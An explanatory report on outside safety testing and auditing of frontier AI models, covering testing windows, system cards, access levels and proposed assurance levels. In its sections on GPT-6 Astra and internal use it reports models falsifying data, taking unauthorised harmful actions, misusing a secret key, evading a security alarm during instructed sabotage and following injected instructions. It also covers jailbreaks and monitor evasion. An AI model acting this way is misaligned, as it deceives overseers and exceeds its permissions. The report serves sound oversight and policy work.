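# Safety audits of frontier AI models: what they cover, what they miss, and what regulators can see

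## What is a safety audit of an AI model, and what would a regulator need to learn from it?

A safety audit of an AI model is a check, by someone other than the company that built it, on whether the company's claims about the model's dangers and safeguards are accurate. People use the word "audit" loosely. It can mean briefly questioning a model over the internet or inspecting a company's records, staff and computer systems. An inspection gives outsiders much better grounds for confidence.

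Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it trails the best model by no more than one year on a broad set of benchmark tests. The paper is a proposal for auditing, and several of its nearly fifty authors work for organisations that test models. Developers are the companies that train and release frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

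### From training to release

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, until its output fits a very large body of text and other data. Further training improves its use of tools and makes it decline certain requests. Engineers save snapshots of the weights during training.

Once the model works well enough, the company's own staff start to use it, often before public release and sometimes without one. This is called internal deployment. Meta limits the term to models that only its own personnel can access, while some researchers also include models that a few invited outside experts can try. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal study, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that staff appear to have used before the public could. It describes using the most capable models to design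 and train their successors as potentially concerning. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer, starts from the expectation that the world's most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

Developers then release the model to customers through an app or a programming interface. After release, they retrain it, make it cheaper to run, and build it into new products, often without letting outsiders examine it again.

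A model can be tested at any point in its development and release, and the timing limits what testers can find. Tests on snapshots during training show abilities as they emerge, while the developer can still change course. Tests before internal deployment address dangers that don't depend on customers, such as a model tampering with the company's own code. Pre-deployment testing usually means testing before release to customers, when staff may already have been using the model for a while. Tests after release cover the product people actually have, but findings can go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. Most outside testers work at this last stage, with the same access as any customer, and only a few get access earlier.

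### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the evaluator typically gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. A capability evaluation might set the model a hacking exercise. A behavioural evaluation might give it a task it cannot honestly complete, to see whether it cheats or lies. To test safeguards, evaluators try to get round them with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, which is called red-teaming.

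Developers run most of these tests themselves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much of the testing was still done in-house. There are good reasons to keep some of it there, since in-house teams know the system best and can test from early in training. But the developer also decides when to launch. An outside tester, meaning any organisation other than the developer that evaluates a model, brings fresh expertise and has less of a stake in the launch date, though using one does not by itself make the test an audit.

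Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for a stricter kind of review, in which an independent third party verifies the developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit covers the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The paper also proposes a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, because audits differ in how much they take on trust.

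Suppose a developer claims that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. An outside tester can send the model a few hundred such requests and count how many get through. An auditor would also want to know things that questioning the model cannot reveal, including whether the tested filter is the same one customers use, what the developer's own failed tests looked like, whether anyone reads the filter's alerts, and who can switch the filter off.

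Financial auditing is the closest familiar comparison. A company prepares its accounts, and an independent auditor examines confidential records to judge whether the accounts are credible and whether the company's internal controls work. Brundage and colleagues compare an AI developer's published safety report to the accounts, and its safety and security measures to the internal controls. As in financial auditing, the developer prepares the report, not the auditor.

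AI auditing is much younger than financial auditing, which took shape in the nineteenth century, when foreign investors were funding American railways. Financial auditing now has professional standards and public bodies that inspect the auditors. Even so, the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of catching deliberate deception. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Brundage and colleagues had written in January that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, although they counted one outside review of an Anthropic risk assessment among the first examples at the lowest level of their scale.

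### The documents developers publish

Three kinds of document come up constantly.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It often includes results from outside testers, but may give little detail about how they reached those results.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, as voluntary. The policy includes a table of thresholds, one of which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models at that level, Anthropic plans filters on requests and answers, access controls for trusted users,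 and protection against theft of the weights. A separate column lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, but the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

A risk report is a developer's periodic argument that the risks from its models and practices are acceptable. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, separately from model releases. A system card mostly describes one model, while a risk report has to connect the threats, test results and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's reports must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports covered, including any model deployed internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company writes the report, and its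 chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve it.

### Who does the testing

Besides the developers, who test their own models, there are four kinds of actor.

- Non-profit testers, such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce, tend to specialise, for example in how long a model can work on its own or in what it knows about biology.
- Commercial testers do the work as a business, like the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic took on in September 2026 to assess it from the inside.
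- Government testing institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by agreement with developers and have no power to compel them.
- Regulators are public authorities with legal power over developers, such as the European Commission under the EU's AI Act.

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI. The UK institute alone had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees.

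### Five things a regulator would need to know

The claim that weak audits leave regulators "blind" is too vague to test until we ask, for a specific fact about a specific model, whether the regulator learns the fact, whether it does so in time to act, and whether anyone besides the developer has checked it. A regulator that hears the fact only from the developer is taking the company's word for it, which is different from being blind. A regulator would need to know five things.

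1. What dangerous capabilities the model has. Can it help someone build a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or carry out AI research with little human help? Testers often need a version of the model with its refusals removed, since a model that declines a question gives no clue as to whether it could have answered.

2. Whether the safeguards work. This goes beyond the model's refusals to the developer's monitoring of accounts, because an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues found that outside testers rarely examined defences at that level.

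3. How the model behaves unsupervised. Does it stay within the task it was given, or does it deceive people, evade controls or enter systems it has no permission to use? The question matters more as models work for longer stretches with tools and code.

4. How the company uses the model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives a usable list: how far internal models surpass public ones, what tasks they do, what share of the changes they make a human reviews, and how long they run without anyone steering them. Its authors also see why companies might hold back, since admitting to high autonomy or light oversight could attract a regulator's attention.

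5. Whether the company follows its own policy. A safety framework is worth little if staff skip the tests it calls for. Anthropic has committed to an outside review of this about once a year, but only of whether it followed its main procedures, not of whether the results were good. Vague promises make such checks harder still, because a reviewer cannot verify a claim that commits the company to nothing in particular.

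### Four routes to the regulator

The most obvious route is company reports, which include system cards, risk reports and, in some jurisdictions, confidential filings. Developers have better access than anyone outside, so their reports can cover all five matters, but they can leave things out, and an outsider will struggle to notice. A system card published on release day also comes too late for anything that happened during internal deployment. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this delay. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage by the model or of automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but the company itself makes that determination.

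Outside auditors can test what a company reports, but this helps a regulator only if the findings reach it. Evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts whose terms regulators rarely see. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give full reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

A regulator can also run its own tests or rely on a government institute to do so. The British and American institutes have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. What a regulator can demand for testing depends on its legal powers, and a finding that an institute shares only with the developer doesn't help the regulator.

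The remaining route is an incident notice, in which a developer, a victim or an employee tells the authorities that something has gone wrong. The notice comes after the event, which is a serious drawback if the event is a catastrophe, but it describes what a model did outside a planned test. In aviation and nuclear power, safety engineers treat near-misses as early warnings, and aviation law requires accidents and major incidents to be reported.

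### The disagreement

Critics argue that limited audits leave the state dependent on what companies choose to tell it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the four outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November because, in many cases, the company approves the members of the assessing team and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. A regulator that relies on an outside assessment learns less than it appears to if the assessment depends on the company's consent.

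The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example of letting a company certify its own product. Brundage and colleagues recount that the US aviation regulator delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the plane's parts itself. Two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

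The opposing view is that company reporting and government checks already give the state enough information. The "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes closest to this view. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to verify what they say. Detailed rules written too early could lock in methods that do not work. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, also warned that if outside audits were compulsory, companies might capture their auditors and the rules might shield established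 firms from competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Conrad Stosz of Transluce helped write both their report and the auditing proposal. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set the standards and supervise the auditors. They doubt only that public agencies can do the audits themselves, because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary specialists. Bogen, the Center's chief technologist, worries instead that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless regulators also have other tools.

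The evidence an auditor needs depends on which of the five matters is being audited. A government institute with a capable team and early access to a model can learn much about its capabilities, its safeguards and some of its behaviour by testing it. For internal use and compliance with policy, the evidence is in logs, meeting notes and employees' memories. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people, and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing.

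## What do outside testers examine before a release, and how long do they get?

Outside testers mostly examine what a model knows about biology, how well it can hack, how it behaves when it works alone, and whether its safeguards hold. They usually get days rather than weeks. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, one outside tester had four working days with the model and another had three days.

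### What the tests cover

Developers choose which dangers to test for, and their lists are similar. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four: cybersecurity, machine-learning research, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. Google also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers and users don't intend. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, with separate tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and manipulation. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and a model's ability to improve AI systems.

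Outsiders check only part of such a list. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it wide discretion. Chemistry tends to be left out altogether. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests of eight companies, and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 it lists no evaluation of chemical risk, by Anthropic or by anyone else. OpenAI has a joint category for biology and chemistry but uses the results of its biology tests to rate the whole category. It gives those tests priority because, it says, a biological attack could do more harm.

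OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names five outside testers and mentions four more firms without naming them. The table lists the card's information about each.

| Outside tester | What it examined | Time allowed | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology knowledge and tasks; biology safeguards | Not stated | Pre-release versions, including one without refusals and two with safeguards |
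| Irregular | Hacking | Not stated | Not stated |
| UK AI Security Institute | Harmful actions outside an assignment; sabotage of safety research; how far people can follow the model's reasoning | Not stated (only "limited") | Not stated |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days | Near-final version |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions in material the model reads | Not stated | A version with safeguards on |
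| Four unnamed firms | Ways round the safeguards | Not stated | Not stated |

Eight of the twelve cells in the last two columns are "not stated". Only Apollo's row includes a length of time, and no row identifies the tested version as the one customers received. A developer may keep training a model, or change the filters around it, after the testers have finished.

SecureBio tested Astra with virology questions, longer tasks that required tools, and a manual review. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest result SecureBio had seen. In OpenAI's own run of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, Astra scored 55.8%. Human virologists averaged 22.1%.

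Refusals complicate these scores. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the count. OpenAI reports a plain score and an upper limit that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra's plain score was 63% and its upper limit was 90%. OpenAI treats 80% as the warning level, so Astra crossed it only when refusals counted as correct. SecureBio also had a version of the model that did not refuse and used it for some of the longer tasks, but its knowledge scores came from the ordinary version.

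Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Astra looked more dangerous in OpenAI's own tests than in the outside ones. OpenAI's experts let it work on attacking a widely used browser with the help of up to 64 agents, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. It also found a way to gain extra privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it, and the evidence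 most directly relevant to that rating came from inside the company.

The four unnamed firms tested the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. They could see which layer of the defences had stopped them, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI also ran an automated search, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed, but the company didn't say whether any of them would have met the criteria it applied to the outside firms.

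The other safeguard tests showed improvement. SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused slightly more harmless ones. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in code, web pages and other material. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% against Sol.

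AI research is the only category for which Astra's card describes no outside test. It is also the only one in which OpenAI claimed that the model needed no special safeguards. OpenAI ran five tests of its own and concluded that Astra's ability to carry out AI research fell short of the High level. Outsiders can clearly test for this ability, because Anthropic reported that METR had tested Mythos 5 for it and reached a conclusion consistent with Anthropic's own.

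### GPT-6 Astra, from first use to publication

OpenAI's staff had Astra before any customer did. Over the summer, earlier OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. Soon afterwards it decided that Astra might reach the Critical level. It encrypted the saved versions of the model, extended monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools, and paused any work that didn't comply. Staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent only after it had passed behavioural tests and gone through a period of restricted use. In its account of the run-up to the release, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and launch by several weeks while it tested protections. In the system card, OpenAI didn't give the date when staff began using Astra or mention any outside test before then.

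Outside testers started later and had very little time. NPR found the details for SecureBio in a disclosure that SecureBio had published. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit that schedule, but then received only four days.

Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, had three days to test Astra. For two of them it could run the model at high volume and read its chain of thought, the working notes that a model produces before it answers. Apollo put Astra through six scenarios. In one, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's character because the model often recognised that it was in a test and the testing period was short.

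The UK AI Security Institute built a new test for Astra, modelled on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the tools and websites, so nothing real was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra took harmful action against simulated targets that had nothing to do with its assignment. When the institute made it clearer that the internet was off limits, this fell to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after getting only an automated reply. It also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and the institute was still testing how much that mattered.

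The institute also examined whether a supervisor could follow the model's reasoning. Without writing any notes, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a supervisor who relies on the notes has less of the reasoning to read. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It made no claim about whether Astra would succeed, because it did not complete its planned tests of Astra working as an agent.

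OpenAI's staff then wrote an internal report on the safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. The published card includes a summary of that report, without details that might help an attacker. OpenAI doesn't mention any outsiders in its description of the decision.

OpenAI released the model and the card together on September 3. On September 9 it revised the chapters on the model's behaviour. Among other changes, it added a warning that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere, and removed a chart that compared models. On September 22 it corrected a set of health scores and added newer versions of several behaviour tests.

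At the top of the card, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests. The card's account of the UK institute's hacking exercise gives no figure for Sol, so customers and officials reading it on release day couldn't tell whether that outside test supported the comparison. The institute also warned that it had examined only a narrow range of behaviour.

### How long testers get

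Information about testing time is scattered across system cards and testers' reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects it for releases up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong, although most quote the original document. The table below uses that list for everything except Astra.

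| Release | Outside tester | Time allowed | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo | Less than a week each | Anthropic and outside researchers |
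| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; US CAISI | 8 days; one week | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute; US CAISI | 3 working days; one week | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio; Apollo | 4 working days; 3 days | SecureBio; OpenAI |

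Astra is the only autumn 2026 release in the table, and the table can't show what is normal for the industry. The blogger's full list has eight entries for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and one for Google, which gave testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. It has none for Meta or xAI. The list includes only releases with a published testing time or enough published dates to infer one, so the missing companies may have allowed more time, less time or no outside testing.

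AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to the standard, assessing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 working days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same figure for most serious risks. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest to that figure. METR received its first version of the model four weeks before the release and worked on it for three weeks. SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended time with Astra.

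Twenty days is a rule of thumb, and a tester that has examined a developer's last three models with the same questions may well need less. Accounts of particular releases are better evidence that testing was rushed. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second version two days later, and released the model on February 5. Apollo expected to need a long time to develop the necessary experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic said the UK institute and Apollo did their work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at "fairly short notice". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expected the shortage of time to get worse.

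Short testing windows hinder the development of new tests most. A tester can run an existing set of questions in a day or two, but these sets become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the flaws in training, since in one task it failed with the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently discovered flaws. Its staff also read transcripts of a biology test and found that some versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from a label in the test software, which was one reason OpenAI retired the test. An outside tester with four days has little time to build a replacement test or check transcripts for such problems.

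Testers can also run out of time between a fix and the release. Before GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute couldn't properly test the final configuration. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a slight overstatement given the other testers, although they were working in a campaign that OpenAI ran.

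Outside testers sometimes get no time with a model before its release. Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). That account relies on unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times and said the decision had caused concern in the British government. The institute tests only by agreement and had worked with Anthropic before.

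### Have the windows shrunk?

In April 2025, press reports said that safety testing at OpenAI had shrunk from months to days. The published dates partly support this. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, although it never said how long each expert had access. For GPT-4o, outside testers started roughly two and a half months before the launch in May 2024. By September 2024, METR had six days with o1-preview, so the drop came before the press reports.

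The trend has been less clear since then. METR got three weeks with o3 and again with GPT-5, then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The most recent test periods in the table are short again, but they involve other testers doing different work, and a biology assessment may need less time than METR's study of how long a model can work on its own. Outside testing appears to have lasted days or a few weeks since late 2024, and nobody has shown that testers are getting months again.

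Models have become much more capable over the same period. METR had six days to test o1-preview, which was far less capable than a model that can attack a browser after a day or two of unassisted work. A model that works for longer takes longer to test. In OpenAI's browser experiment, one attack chain took 41 hours, most of the time Apollo had for its entire assessment.

Outsiders also know more about testing conditions than they used to. SecureBio follows the AEF-1 standard in every assessment and adds principles of its own. Following the standard didn't get SecureBio more time, but it did lead SecureBio to disclose the four days. People outside the two organisations know about them only because of that disclosure, since OpenAI didn't mention them in its card.

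### Late cards, missing cards and the pace of releases

Some models came out in the spring of 2025 without a system card, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the card still hadn't appeared, a week after a Google spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". The spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release, but nobody outside the company could check this.

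When the card did come out, an AI governance expert called it meagre. Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and had drawn the same criticism. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, which shows that a developer that decides which models count as frontier can also decide which ones need a report.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published safety documents for major models since then, and Astra's is very long. The remaining difficulty is keeping up with the products. OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's card 19 days after the launch, and a week later it added dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. A 20-day assessment of Astra that began on release day would still have been under way when Sol and Luna were added.

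Smaller models don't necessarily behave like the flagship. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model with a browsing task comes across a message board full of instructions to misbehave. Astra never carried out the unauthorised action, but GPT-6 Sol did so in 11% of the runs in which it found the board. The chapters on Sol's and Luna's behaviour contain only OpenAI's own tests. A similar worry came up in 2025, when Google said it would publish one fuller report for each family of models. An expert quoted by Fortune pointed out that versions tailored for coding or cybersecurity can act very differently from the model they come from.

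Developers have a reason not to repeat a full assessment for every release. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it showed no new worrying traits. If the comparison is right, a second full assessment would add little. But someone outside the company would still have to check the comparison, because it is also a claim about safety.

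### The developers' reply

Developers answer that the days before a launch are only a small part of the testing, which they do throughout training and continue after release. For example, outside testers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, and the launch fell in the middle of that period. For Astra, OpenAI says that it continues to look for jailbreaks while customers use the model, and keeps a team ready to respond to new ones. It also says that its red-teaming firms already know its policies and defences because they have worked with it over several launches.

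This reply is strong for safeguards. A company can change a filter within hours, and attackers will keep inventing new tricks whatever testers found earlier. Releasing a model to a limited group first also lets testers examine it before the wider public can use it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes this arrangement, with the biology safeguards assessed after OpenAI had opened the model to a limited set of users.

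Later testing is a weaker remedy when the concern is the model's abilities. If a test in October shows that a model can help make a weapon, that help was already available to people who had access in September. Later testing also can't prevent harm inside the company before the launch.

Testing earlier has its own drawback, because the model is unfinished. METR worked with an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute with an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A version closer to the final one leaves less time for testing before the launch, unless the company is willing to wait. OpenAI was willing to delay parts of Astra's development and launch for several weeks to test its protections, but SecureBio got only four working days in that period. A somewhat longer delay, or an earlier start for outsiders within those weeks, would have come much closer to the testers' own standard.

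### What outsiders rarely examine

Nearly all of this testing examines the model rather than the company that runs it. OpenAI's system card for Astra covers the company's security, its internal use of the model and how it decided to launch, but the only evidence on these topics is OpenAI's own description.

Information security matters because a thief who copies the weights gets a model without the company's filters or monitoring. OpenAI lists encryption, access controls, barriers between its networks, and programmes to detect spies and careless staff. It reports continuous automated testing of the barriers, but doesn't mention an outside team that tried to steal the weights or get from one network into another. The card does include work by Irregular, a security firm, but Irregular measured how well Astra attacks other people's systems.

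OpenAI publishes a fair amount about internal deployment, and some of it is unflattering. Its researchers replayed 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own work and counted how often each model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra did so 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without authorisation. The researchers also instructed Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, and found that it sometimes avoided setting off the alarm that pages the security team. These results are useful, but OpenAI chose the tasks, built the simulation and graded the outcome itself.

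Among outsiders, the UK institute came closest when it tested whether Astra would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company. It found no instance of sabotage. But a test in a simulated company can't show what permissions OpenAI gives its agents, how quickly its staff respond to alarms, or how many they ignore.

Decision-making gets the least outside scrutiny. The card names the Safety Advisory Group and gives its conclusion, but doesn't record who disagreed, what evidence the members found weak, or whether the launch date came up. Outside testers could not have learned this from the model, even with more than four days of access.

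## What are outside assessors allowed to see, and to publish?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give some outsiders access to internal records and staff as well as models. At Anthropic, six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. OpenAI agreed to narrower assessments by four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

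### Kinds of access

Outside assessors' access ranges from the product anyone can buy to the company's own files and staff. Assessors who test the public product can learn what a customer, including a malicious one, can get from it, but they may miss capabilities that the model's refusals conceal.

A version without safeguards removes most of that uncertainty. An assessor who can switch the filters on and off can also see how much of the protection comes from them. This is still "black-box" access, meaning the assessor sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

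Some assessors also get the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes as it reasons. Companies may show customers a tidied summary, but the raw notes can reveal that a model suspected it was being tested or cheated deliberately. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company supplied raw chains of thought from its most capable internal models. The notes help only if they contain the model's important reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute's work on Astra suggests that models can do more and more without them.

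Checkpoints are snapshots of a model that engineers save during training. If the model starts to deceive people between one checkpoint and the next, an assessor with access to both knows which stretch of training to examine. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

An assessor with access to the model's weights can study what happens inside the model as it works, or train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary tests missed. This full access is called "white-box", and partial access is called "grey-box". According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group that later became METR still needed to test the launch version of GPT-4 and do its own further training before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to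 verify rigorous claims about loss of control.

Training data and logs help explain the model's behaviour. The data can show whether the model was trained on a test's questions, and the training records can show whether training rewarded it for cheating. Logs from internal use cover real work, which gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Records of computing use can reveal a training run that the company did not disclose.

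Documents and interviews are the main evidence about the company itself. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic provided existing internal material, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on this non-public evidence. An assessor can learn from a policy document that the company required a test, and from an interview that staff skipped it. Because both sources come from the company, a careful assessor compares them with the logs.

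### The four assurance levels

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues rate how much confidence an audit deserves, based on its access, its length and the auditor's independence. A high level doesn't mean that a company's safeguards are good, because a thorough audit could conclude with high confidence that they are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
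|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some documents and key staff | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' internals; samples of logs and training data; computing and decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
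| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little | Possibly late 2027 |

In the earlier example, a developer claims that its filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, an auditor can attack the filter for three weeks and report whether it held. But the auditor largely has to take the company's word for how the filter is used elsewhere, and may miss attacks that need unusual skill.

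At AAL-2, the auditor checks that customers get the same system it tested. It also repeats some of the company's own tests to see whether the company published only flattering results, and reads the decision records to see whether staff followed the release procedure. These checks should expose carelessness, but they could still miss a problem in an area the auditor didn't sample, or a long-running effort to hide something.

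An AAL-3 auditor stays for years, watches the company make major decisions, and can investigate anything. The auditor should detect most concealment, but a determined company might still hide something by corrupting the monitoring system itself. AAL-4 is meant to catch even that, including a company that secretly runs a copy of the model with the filter removed. The paper borrows this standard from arms control and suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

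In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. The best assessments then examined one system for a limited period and relied heavily on the company's statements. AAL-2 looked achievable within months if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

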